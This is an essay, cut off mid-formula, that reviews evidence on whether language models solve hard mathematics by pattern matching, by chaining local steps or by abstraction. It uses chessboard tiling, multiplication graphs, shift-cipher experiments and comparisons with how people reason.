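# Do language models reason abstractly or match patterns? The evidence from hard mathematics

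## The question, the terms and a worked example

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The strongest models solve many mathematical problems that were not in their training data, and researchers disagree about how. A model might match each new problem to similar old ones, work forward in small steps, or use general concepts as mathematicians do. For some years, researchers cited very low scores on the hardest mathematics tests as evidence in this dispute. Most of those scores have since risen steeply without settling the disagreement.

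### Training and chain of thought

Training starts with a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). The network reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including worked solutions to mathematical problems. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an argument is valid. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, see a mismatch because training targets the likely next token, while a proof has to hold as a whole.

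Developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model gets problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number, or a piece of code that must pass tests. It writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. A model that has learned in this way to write out long working before it answers is called a reasoning model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these systems improved particularly in mathematics, coding and science. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer reached through a lucky resemblance gets the same reward as one reached by a sound argument, so we can't tell from the reward which way of solving problems the model learned.

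A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before its answer. Writing it helps because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with thirty dependent steps may not fit into a single pass. If the model writes down the result of each step, later steps can start from that text, and the total computation grows with the length of the working. The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites a theoretical result that models of this design can, in principle, carry out general reasoning with written working. The result does not establish whether training produces such reasoning.

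The steps a model writes out are also not a reliable record of how it got its answer. Amjad and colleagues show a model's solution to a word problem about two girls planting flowers. Every line of the algebra follows and the last line gives 5 flowers each, but the model then gives 6 as its final answer.

### Three routes to an answer

Pattern matching means solving a problem by recognising that it resembles examples seen before and adapting their solutions. Local reasoning means reaching a conclusion through many steps, each of which needs only a few facts at hand. An abstraction is a concept or representation that omits irrelevant detail and applies to many cases. Abstract reasoning means solving a problem by working with an abstraction instead of the details.

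Researchers do not agree on what would make a model an abstract reasoner, as Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) observe in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* Their experiment shows how much the answer depends on the definition. They took a small model, LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters, which scored near chance on several pattern-finding puzzles. They then retrained only its input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and kept the rest frozen. The model became near-perfect on some of the puzzles, so perhaps the frozen part already contained general machinery. But the tuning did not always carry over from one dataset to another, so the model would not qualify if an abstract reasoner must handle any input. Yun and colleagues think that requirement is too strict, because most people would call an old-fashioned database program abstract even though it accepts input only in its own format.

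A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black posed in 1946 makes the three routes easier to tell apart. Removing two diagonally opposite corners from an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have exactly the right area, but they cannot cover the board.

A solver who has seen the puzzle before can recognise it and reply "impossible" without having to think about dominoes. This is pure pattern matching. It is fast and gives the correct answer.

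A local reasoner lays dominoes and follows the consequences. On a 4×4 board without its top-left and bottom-right corners, the whole search is short enough to write out. Each square is labelled by its row and then its column, so 1-2 is the square in row 1, column 2. A domino covering 1-2 must also cover either 2-2 or 1-3.

- Suppose 1-2 goes with 2-2. Then 2-1 has only 3-1 left, 4-1 has only 4-2, 4-3 has only 3-3, 3-4 has only 2-4, and 1-4 has only 1-3. Squares 2-3 and 3-2 are left over, and they do not share a side.
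- Suppose 1-2 goes with 1-3, which forces 1-4 onto 2-4. If 2-1 now goes with 2-2, then 2-3 must take 3-3, and 3-4 has no free neighbour.
- Suppose 1-2 goes with 1-3 as before, but 2-1 goes with 3-1. Then 4-1 takes 4-2, 4-3 takes 3-3, and again 3-4 has no free neighbour.

That is a complete proof, and each step involves only one square and its neighbours, but this method produces very long proofs on larger boards. SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold together, have this problem. The usual encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each possible domino position, plus constraints requiring exactly one domino to cover each square. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that on a 20×20 board a leading solver, KISSAT, produced a proof of more than 65 million clauses, where a clause is one line of the proof. Better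 engineering will not prevent this, because any proof by resolution, the rule of inference behind these solvers, must grow exponentially with the size of the board.

The third route uses the board's colours. *Tilings*, by Ardila and Stanley, gives the standard argument. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. The argument depends only on these two counts, not on where the dominoes lie. It also works for a 20×20 or 1000×1000 board, and for any two missing squares of the same colour.

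In the 4×4 search, every stranded square (2-3, 3-2 and 3-4) was the colour that the board has more of. A local reasoner doesn't need to notice this, but one who did would be close to finding the colour argument.

The best computer proofs of the puzzle mix the routes. Bryant and colleagues move across the board column by column and keep a tally of the horizontal dominoes that cross from each column into the next. A crossing domino counts as plus or minus one, depending on the colour of the square at its left end. The two colours balance within a full column, so the tally cannot change from one column to the next. The missing corner on the left fixes the tally at one value, but the missing corner on the right requires a different one, which is a contradiction. The proofs keep the tally modulo 3, which is enough to tell the two values apart. Each step is as small as a step in the case search,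 but it concerns a quantity that does not appear in the original constraints. With the tally, proofs stay below a million clauses for boards up to about 140×140. Proving each recurring piece of the argument once and reusing it raises that limit to 384×384. So a long chain of small steps in a model's working does not rule out abstraction, since an abstraction may be what makes the chain short enough to finish.

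### A different pair of squares

A variant of the puzzle puts the corners back and removes one black square and one white square, anywhere on the board. The wording hardly changes, but the recalled answer is now wrong, because a covering always exists. This result is known as Gomory's theorem, after the mathematician Ralph Gomory.

The colour count cannot prove this, because it shows only that one obstacle is absent. The proof needs another idea, a closed path that moves between neighbouring squares, visits every square once and returns to its start. Colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves two stretches, each with an even number of squares (one stretch is empty if the missing squares are next to each other on the path). A solver can then cover both stretches by laying dominoes end to end. This argument works for all 1,024 possible pairs, whereas a local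 reasoner can reach the same result by taking each pair in turn and searching until it finds a covering.

Equal numbers of black and white squares don't guarantee a tiling, either. If we remove two squares of each colour, including both neighbours of a corner square but not the corner itself, the counts still match, but no domino can cover the corner. A solver who has memorised "equal colours, so possible" gets this board wrong, just as one who has memorised "impossible" gets Gomory's board wrong. People and models can recall a rule, like an answer, without considering whether it applies.

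A correct answer is therefore limited evidence of how a model reached it. On the original board, recall, search and the colour argument all give the answer "impossible". On Gomory's board, "impossible" would be decent evidence that the model had wrongly recalled the answer to the original puzzle, but "possible" could come from a search, from the path argument, or from memory of the theorem, which has been in print since 1973. *Are Language Models Puzzle Prodigies?* (2024) tests models on a board-tiling task based on the puzzle and prints the colour argument in full. For any model trained on later text, the training data may include both the puzzle and its variants. Asking for a proof helps somewhat, though a model can also recall a published proof.

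### Three abilities and two senses of "new"

The question "Can it reason abstractly?" conflates at least three abilities. One is applying an abstraction already learned. A solver shows this ability if it is told to colour the board and then correctly answers a question about a different pair of same-coloured squares.

Choosing the right abstraction without a prompt is harder, and people find it hard too. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* describes an experiment by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which more people solved the chessboard puzzle when its crucial features stood out. This hint directed their attention without adding any new mathematics. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, found that chess experts do better on the puzzle but have less of an "aha!" experience, which would make sense if they already have the colours in mind. Choosing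 well also means recognising when a familiar idea is unnecessary or unhelpful. *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017) points out that colours are unnecessary if the side of the board is an odd number, because removing two squares leaves an odd number of squares and dominoes cover an even number. And if the task is to cover a 10×10 board with 1×4 tiles, the usual two colours don't help. Ardila and Stanley use four colours, arranged so that every tile covers an even number of squares of each. There are 25 squares of each colour, which is an odd number, so no covering exists.

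The remaining ability is making a new abstraction when none the solver has learned will do. Ardila and Stanley give an example of this too. The problem is to cover a triangular arrangement of hexagons with tiles made of three hexagons each. The mathematician John Conway worked out exactly which sizes of triangle allow it, using a group (an algebraic structure) in which the order of operations matters. There is a proof that colouring arguments alone could never establish his result, so a solver who knew only those would have been stuck. But groups of this kind were already known, and Conway found a way to use one to represent information about tiles. The line between choosing a concept and making one is blurry, which will matter for evidence that depends on the distinction.

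Automated reasoning has a smaller version of the same difficulty. A SAT solver could avoid the explosion of cases by introducing new variables, such as those that encode the colour tally. But *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (2024) notes that there is no widely applicable method for choosing these variables. Some specialised solvers have found short proofs of the chessboard puzzle automatically, but they perform worse than ordinary solvers on other kinds of problem.

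An abstraction can also be "new" in two senses, either to the solver only or to the literature. A child who has never heard of the puzzle and thinks of colouring the squares has found an idea that is new to the child, though it has been in books since the 1940s. It is very hard to establish that a language model has done the same, because the colouring trick is almost certainly in its training data and few outsiders can search that data. Novelty to the literature is easier to check, and AI proofs of open problems now supply cases to examine, but the proof of a new theorem may use only old concepts.

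### Why mathematics, and the three views

Researchers test reasoning with mathematics partly because its answers are right or wrong and a program can often check them. The problems range from school arithmetic to unsolved questions. Amjad and colleagues add that mathematics demands abstraction and many-step deduction together, which everyday conversation rarely does. A tester can also change one detail, as with the missing squares, and know exactly how the answer should change. Before language models existed, McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, proposed the chessboard puzzle as a challenge for theorem-proving programs, because the usual proof by parity and counting is hard to translate into the logic those programs used. But many mathematical tests score only the final answer, and some of their questions may have leaked into the training data.

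The pattern-matching view is that models succeed because they have seen so many solved problems that most new ones closely resemble one of them. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, held a strong form of this view in 2024. The local-reasoning view is that models go beyond their examples by chaining small, familiar inferences, but get stuck when a problem cannot be solved by a chain of manageable length without a new idea. The abstraction view is that training leads models to form general concepts, which they apply to unfamiliar cases. One solution can involve all three processes, so the views conflict mainly over which one models rely on when a problem does not closely resemble any in the training data.

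## The view that models match patterns, and the reply that people do too

Models often solve problems that nobody has written down before, so they can't only be looking up stored answers. A stronger version of the pattern-matching view is that a model stores fragments of many solutions and joins them, which lets it solve a new problem if every part of it has appeared in earlier ones. This would explain why models succeed on unseen problems and why they sometimes fail on problems that look easier. The best-known evidence dates from 2023 and concerns models that developers have since replaced, so the scores are out of date, though people still use the arguments.

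### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on tasks where they could write down every step. They drew each task as a computation graph, in which each point is a value that comes up while an algorithm runs and arrows lead to it from the values that produced it. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Long multiplication computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6. It then computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts the 3 after it to give 343. The depth of a graph is the length of its longest path, which here runs through a multiplication, a carry, an addition and the final joining of digits. Its width is roughly the number of values a solver has to track at once. Multiplying longer numbers increases both depth and width.

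In the graph, a fragment is a value together with everything that led to it. The fragment "7 × 9, write 3, carry 6" appears in 7 × 49, 7 × 59 and 7 × 129. A model trained on enough examples of it could produce the result directly, without a general method for multiplying. Dziri and colleagues proposed that models solve many-step problems by matching fragments of the graph to fragments from training and putting them in sequence. If so, a model should fail when a problem needs fragments that are too large or too rare to have appeared in its training data.

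The second task, after multiplication, was a type of logic puzzle known as Einstein's puzzle. Clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the red house" determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on, and the answer is a grid of houses and attributes. The graph starts from the clues, and each step fills at least one cell using as few clues as possible. A third task was to pick numbers from a list to get the highest possible sum without picking two neighbours.

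GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest. Adding houses and attributes to the puzzles lowered accuracy, as did adding digits to the multiplications. Giving the models a few worked examples did not change the trend.

To test whether the models just needed practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 logic puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when the training examples included every step of the algorithm. The researchers also looked for "grokking", a late jump from memorising examples to following a general rule,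 which others had seen in small networks. No jump occurred, although they kept training on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 without written steps and $40,000 with them.

By contrast, a student who knows long multiplication makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer, but their accuracy does not collapse just past the longest numbers in their homework.

Dziri and colleagues also counted how often the fragments in GPT-3's working had appeared in its training examples. Fragments behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. When the researchers sorted the mistakes in the working, they found that most single steps were right, and that wrong values more often came from a correct step applied to an earlier error than from a fresh mistake. But sometimes the answer was right even though the working was wrong.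 For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the steps. Those answers can't have come from the steps alone, and the researchers suggest that the model remembered many questions together with their answers.

I don't find the fragment count fully convincing, because it is only a correlation. Problems made of common fragments may be easier for some other reason, such as having more zeros and fewer carries. The fall in accuracy with size doesn't by itself favour pattern matching, because a solver that works in small steps and occasionally makes a mistake will also do worse on longer problems. The sudden drop beyond the training sizes is better evidence, but it also has another possible explanation. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, from UChicago News, describes experiments in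 which models with two to twelve layers stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit multiplication after standard training. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of storing early results for use in later digits.

### Ciphers and familiar text

Separating familiarity from difficulty requires tasks that are equally hard but not equally common. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) identified several in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word would do better when the task is common in internet text, when the correct output is probable text, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable text. They expected this even for tasks with exactly one right answer, where the probability of the text should not matter.

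Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". There are 25 possible shifts, and decoding works the same way for all of them. But people use some far more than others. Online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. These three were the most common in a large sample of web text.

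The researchers told GPT-4 which shift to use, showed it an example and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every one of the 22 uncommon shifts. Several other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Version | GPT-4 accuracy |
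|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | first letters (common) | 76% |
| | second letters (rare) | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit (common) | 33% |
| | (7/5)x + 31 (rare) | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order (common) | 80% |
| | reverse alphabetical order (rare) | 32% |
| Sort numbers | ascending order | 82% |
| | descending order | 80% |

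Sorting numbers is a useful control. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of the output's probability by keeping the shift at 13 and changing the sentences. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of sentences made by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the word order. The input's probability had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead, it got 21% of probable ones right and 11% of improbable ones.

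McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the output with Bayes' rule:

P(decoding | message) ∝ P(message | decoding) × P(decoding)

The first factor on the right is the probability that this decoding, put through the cipher, gives this message. For someone who has mastered the cipher, it is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for all others, so the second factor, the probability of the sentence as ordinary text, makes no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives wrong decodings some probability, so the second factor matters. Suppose that, judging by the letters alone, "owl" is ten times as likely as "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely in that place in the sentence. Overall, "own" is then a hundred times as likely. GPT-4 made this mistake when it replaced "owl" with "own" in a sentence about people building a bridge of their owl. With a shift of 10, which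 it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous lines instead, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

The researchers claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. They mostly used simple prompts that did not ask for written working. This was fair for comparing two tasks, but it did not produce the models' best performance on either.

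The "owl" mistake doesn't prove much on its own, because a person who knew the cipher but had a smudged copy of the message would probably guess "own" too. The gap between a shift of 2 and a shift of 3 is harder to dismiss.

### A library of small programs

François Chollet described the same idea in terms of programs in a December 2024 post about OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He compared a language model to a repository of small programs that it has absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves the program that fits it best, and the model applies that program to the input. The programs are templates with blanks to fill in, so a template for alphabetical sorting can handle a list that nobody has ever sorted. In his account, such a system could become extremely skilled at almost anything given the right training data, but it could not put together a new program for a task that fits none of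 its templates.

GPT-4's cipher scores fit this account well if it had separate templates for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and none that let the size of the shift vary. But a template that did would be the general method for shift ciphers, and most definitions would count it as an abstraction. So templates and abstractions differ partly in how much the solver can vary. Someone who holds Chollet's view could accept that models have many abstractions and still deny that they can make new ones.

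Chollet himself thought o3 had gone beyond retrieval. He concluded from its results on his ARC puzzles that it was searching through possible chains of thought and assembling new programs in words, so his strongest claims are about models that can't do this.

### Where the views disagree

All three views of how models reason are consistent with better results on short, familiar problems than on long ones. Ciphers that shift letters by an unusual amount distinguish these views better. If a model counts along the alphabet one letter at a time, a shift of 2 should be no harder than a shift of 3, and 13 should be harder than either. If it has a general concept of shifting, accuracy should be about the same for all 25 shifts. Only the pattern-matching view predicts that accuracy will depend on how often each shift appears in text, with 13 easier than 2.

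The views also predict different effects of practice. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of messages with a shift of 7. If the model stores a separate pattern for each shift, it should improve at shifts of 7 but stay poor at shifts of 8. If it has learned to count along the alphabet or to shift by any amount, it should improve at both. Perturbation tests, which change a problem's details but not its logic, apply the same reasoning to ordinary mathematics.

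These predictions are about averages, so a single failure can't confirm them. A model might fail at a shift of 2 because it skipped its working or misread a letter. Testing the predictions requires checking whether failure rates rise with rarity after allowing for the number of steps.

### The same tasks with reasoning models

The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed with reasoning models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tests to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. When making words from letters, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

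The researchers suspected that these tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It handled cipher shifts of 12 and 13 equally well on ordinary sentences, but did worse with 12 when the sentences were improbable. The probability of the output still mattered a great deal. Accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

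McCoy and colleagues also counted how many tokens o1 used before it answered. For ciphers and for making words from letters, it used far more on the rare version than on the common one, even where it was almost equally accurate on both. My guess is that o1 had a shortcut for the common version and had to work through the rare one step by step. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company did not show users o1's working.

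Later models did better on rare shifts. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 20 model settings on all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, decoded 98.4% of the messages, while the small Llama 3.1 8B decoded less than 1%. Each message was a single seven-letter word that is common in web text, so the test was easier than decoding whole sentences and did not measure the effect of improbable outputs. But knowing only the three popular shifts would not be enough to score 98.4% across all 25. Some of the remaining errors also looked like slips in one step of a general method. With a shift of 10, for example, GPT-4o often went wrong because it misplaced "s" and "t" in the alphabet.

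The results on multiplication are less clear. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers and o1 only beyond nine digits. Deng still considered this a major flaw, because a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test on a personal website, found that no model could multiply its pair of nine-digit numbers in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven of its multiplication problems on each of five tries. Random digits would have made a much better test, because the problems were ones like 123 × 456 and 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. People like typing digits in sequence, so the products may well be in the training data.

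Larger tests still show steep declines in accuracy. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) used 10,000 problems and scored each one by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. For example, 47 × 36 scores 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems that scored above 100. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly, so misreading does not explain the errors. But the tests included older systems such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not measure how well the best models of late 2026 can multiply.

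This decline could be due to missing patterns or to accumulated slips. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, favours missing patterns, and cites a finding that models are worse at the last digit of a product than at the first. A solver who works through the steps should find the last digit easier, because in 351 × 373 it depends only on 1 × 3, while the first depends on nearly all the digits. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) offers evidence for slips. It describes a system that splits a multiplication into parts and takes a vote among several attempts at each part, and this system got every five-digit multiplication right. Voting can only help if the model already gets the parts right most of the time, so the single attempts must have failed largely through slips.

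The claim that language models have no general method for these tasks was plausible for GPT-4 when it answered without written working, but it is not plausible for reasoning models on shift ciphers. The weaker claim that models do better on familiar tasks and probable answers when a task is hard enough to cause errors has held up better, at least through o1.

### Do people reason any differently?

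Another reply is that much of the evidence may be right but doesn't count against the models, because people also do better with familiar material. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which people who could correctly state the rule for even numbers sometimes called 798 odd. Many who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400.

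Their own study compared 142 people with 46 language models on short stories about everyday events. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north of Ali (the correct answer) or south. The study used 433 two-choice questions in 11 categories. Some asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause.

People got only 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. They did slightly better when the thing to the north was distant, like Chicago, than when it was nearby, like a painting, though turning around doesn't change where either one is. Other details mattered much more. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced coffee in the question, fewer than 1% said the stew gets colder.

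The models often made mistakes on the same kinds of questions as people. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google that got 61% right overall, matched people most closely. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. The match was looser for individual questions, but it remained after the researchers allowed for how common the words were. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong often got it wrong again later and gave reasons for their answer, so carelessness can't explain all the errors.

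I'm not sure all of them are errors, though. If a story mentions that someone turns on the stove, we expect the stove to matter, and we may assume the stew is about to go on it. The people who answered "warmer" could have understood heat and guessed at what the writer meant. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. Models trained on human writing would have learned the same expectation. The match between people and models would still be real, but it would be less clearly a match in how they reason.

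The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, to find which heads respond to the abstract relation in a story and which to its particular content. They changed either "north" to "south", which should change the answer, or "painting" to "mountain", which should not. They ran the model on the changed story, copied one head's activity into a run on the original story, and measured how much the answer changed.

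Studdiford and Lupyan found both content-sensitive and abstract heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma-4-12b's answers less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads did less damage than switching off heads at random, and tests on other models gave similar results. They conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the experiment mainly measured how closely the model's answers resembled people's, not whether they were correct. If people answer differently about coffee and stew, a head that responds to both in the same way can't help a model copy that difference. The researchers also report that switching off the content-sensitive heads did more harm to the model's preference for correct answers, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker.

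The most accurate models were also less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly by avoiding common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine these models' inner workings and draw no strong conclusion about them. Their best guess is that training has made the models better at forming abstractions that suit the task, without making their representations more abstract in general.

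They limit their conclusion in other ways too. They found some abstract representations in models, and they accept that people can think abstractly, since a person who gets the painting question wrong can stop, think again and see the mistake. Their evidence is also about everyday cause and effect, where they think matching patterns works well because the details usually matter. Arithmetic and formal logic require people to ignore details, which, in their view, is why people find them hard and rely on diagrams, written procedures and pen and paper.

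The reply that people match patterns too is a good answer to the claim that a system can't be reasoning if irrelevant details affect it, because the same argument would imply that people can't reason. But the reply doesn't show that a mathematician or a model writing a proof is doing what the participants did with the stew.

### A term without a test

Some of this disagreement is about what "abstract reasoning" means. A 2024 paper by Gaël Gendron and colleagues concluded that language models are not strong abstract reasoners because they did badly on unfamiliar puzzles without further training. In response, Yun and colleagues ask why performance without further training should be the test of abstract reasoning.

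They borrow an argument about thermostats from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thermostat's mechanism is so simple that we could connect it to other equipment and control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. In that sense it is extremely abstract, but nobody would call it intelligent. More sophisticated systems are harder to transfer to other uses, because they fit their surroundings more closely and have to adapt to new ones. A person would also need time to adjust if the usual signals changed. If we care about abstract reasoning because we want to know whether models are like people, it makes little sense to forbid the models to adapt.

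But our interest might be practical. A company that wants one system for many jobs would like it to work immediately on each new one, and a test without preparation is the right way to check that. Yun and colleagues think researchers should say which question they are asking, since one experiment may not answer both.

A follow-up to their input-layer experiment shows how hard it is to interpret adaptation. They retrained that layer on one type of visual puzzle, described in words, and then on a harder type. After the first round, 80 examples of the harder puzzles were enough for the model to do about as well as one trained directly on 8,000. The model gained nearly as much when they shuffled the answers in the first round so that there was no rule to learn. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting used to the words and features in the puzzles rather than from transferring an abstract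 skill, as people who hold the pattern-matching view would have expected.

Others think that no such experiment could show that a model reasons. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that model output only looks like inference. They focus on abduction, inferring a likely explanation from evidence, as when we see a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. They accept that models often choose good explanations, nearly as well as people do. But they say a model does this by choosing likely next words, and the words look like reasoning because people who were reasoning wrote the training text. In their account, asking a model to think step by step improves its answers because text in that style tends to contain correct solutions. They add that the model does not check its explanations against the world, and that a model trained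 only on astrology would give answers an astrologer would find plausible.

The point about checking is good, but it applies less to mathematics than to most subjects, because a proof does not need to be compared with the world and the training of reasoning models already includes automatic checks. Floridi and colleagues say that adding outside systems to do the checking only confirms their argument.

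The argument from next-word prediction seems weaker to me. A network that had learned long multiplication perfectly would still produce its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next digit and putting almost all of the probability on the right one. So we can't tell from the fact that a model outputs probabilities whether it calculated them by matching fragments, following a procedure or using a general concept. And if we define reasoning so that no next-word predictor can do it, then neither GPT-4's 2% on a shift of 2 nor o3-mini's 98.4% is evidence about whether models reason.

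## The view that models chain local steps

If models reason by chaining local steps, they should be able to combine facts that never appeared together in their training data, as long as other familiar facts connect them. Experiments with small models support this and show when it fails.

### Why intermediate steps help

Writing out steps gives a model more computation, but no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace a further benefit to the way topics cluster in training text. A Wikipedia page about a city usually describes its climate, and a page about a country names the capital but rarely mentions the capital's climate. Few training texts therefore connect a question about the climate of France's capital directly to the answer. If the model first writes that the capital of France is Paris, each step connects facts that often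 appear together in its training text.

The same idea works for probabilities. Suppose X and Y rarely appear together, but each often appears with Z. If X affects Y only through Z, then

P(Y | X) = Σ_Z P(Y | Z) P(Z | X)

where the sum runs over all values of Z. Let X be overnight rain, Z wet roads and Y a late bus. Say that roads are wet on 90% of mornings after rain, and that the bus is late on 30% of wet mornings and 10% of dry ones. After rain, the chance of a late bus is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 28%. Someone with one set of records about rain and roads, and another about roads and buses, could work this out without ever seeing rain and buses in the same table. Without the intermediate step, their best guess would be how often the bus is late overall, which is 15% if a quarter of all mornings are wet. (The formula fails if rain also delays the bus in some other way, such as by bringing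 more passengers.)

Prystawski and colleagues proved that chaining helps in a simple case, where variables form a line and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. They assumed a learner whose estimates are pulled somewhat towards giving every value the same probability. For two variables that never appear together, nothing counteracts the pull, so the direct estimate is uniform. For neighbours, the estimate is a mixture of the truth and the uniform guess. Chaining the neighbours' estimates gives, on average,

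λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ) × (uniform guess)

with λ between 0 and 1. The squared bias is then (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, which is always an improvement. But λ gets smaller with every link, so a long chain improves on the direct guess by less.

They then tested the idea on networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which directly influenced others. For each of ten networks, they trained a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) from scratch on a million samples. Each sample included one variable and those near it in the network, with about a fifth of them left out. They chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables, made sure the two variables in each pair never appeared in the same sample, and tested the model on those pairs.

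The model's estimates were significantly better when it wrote down values for relevant intermediate variables before answering. It did about as well when it chose the variables itself as when the researchers chose them. Irrelevant variables didn't help. In 70% of cases, the variables the model chose accounted for all the influence between the pair of variables.

The benefit of writing intermediate steps depended on the training data. It was small when each sample contained nearly all the variables. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the model chose a sufficient set only 34% of the time, and its estimates stayed close to the overall frequencies, like the 15% guess about the bus. Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. A model that wrote intermediate steps was as accurate after about 200 million tokens of local data as one that answered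 directly after about 650 million tokens of nearly complete samples, even though the second model had seen the tested pairs together.

This is good evidence that a transformer can correctly combine facts that were never combined in its training data, and that it can choose which facts to combine. But the training data already had a name for every useful intermediate variable. Prystawski and colleagues left abstraction for future work and expected that allowing abstract steps would make good steps much harder to choose.

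### One ring or two

Some answers depend on many facts at once. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied an especially clean example, which they call the cycle task. The input is a shuffled list of links between labelled points, and the question is whether the links lead from one given point to another. Here is a small case, where we want to get from a to t:

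a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t, x→q

Starting from a, the links lead to x, then q, then back to a, so there is no route to t. The six points form two separate triangles. Now change where two of the links end:

a→x, n→y, q→t, t→n, y→a, x→q

This time the links lead from a to x to q to t. The points form a single ring of six.

Counting the links at each point doesn't distinguish these cases, because every point has one link in and one link out in both lists. Looking at two links doesn't help either, because exactly 6 of the 15 possible pairs share a point in both cases. The labels are shuffled for every example, so checking whether the two links touch a or t adds no information. Three links are sometimes enough, because 2 of the 20 possible triples in the two-triangle case form a triangle, which never happens in the ring of six.

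Larger rings are much harder. No set of 11 links helps distinguish two rings of 12 from one ring of 24. Twelve links are enough if they form a complete ring, but when there are two rings, a given set of 12 does so in only about one in 1.35 million examples. Following the links one at a time is still easy.

Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with what they call the globality degree of a task. It is the smallest number of input tokens that carry usable information about the answer, when the solver also knows how often each token occurs in the input. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

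I(X[S], P̂_X ; Y) ≥ 1/poly(n)

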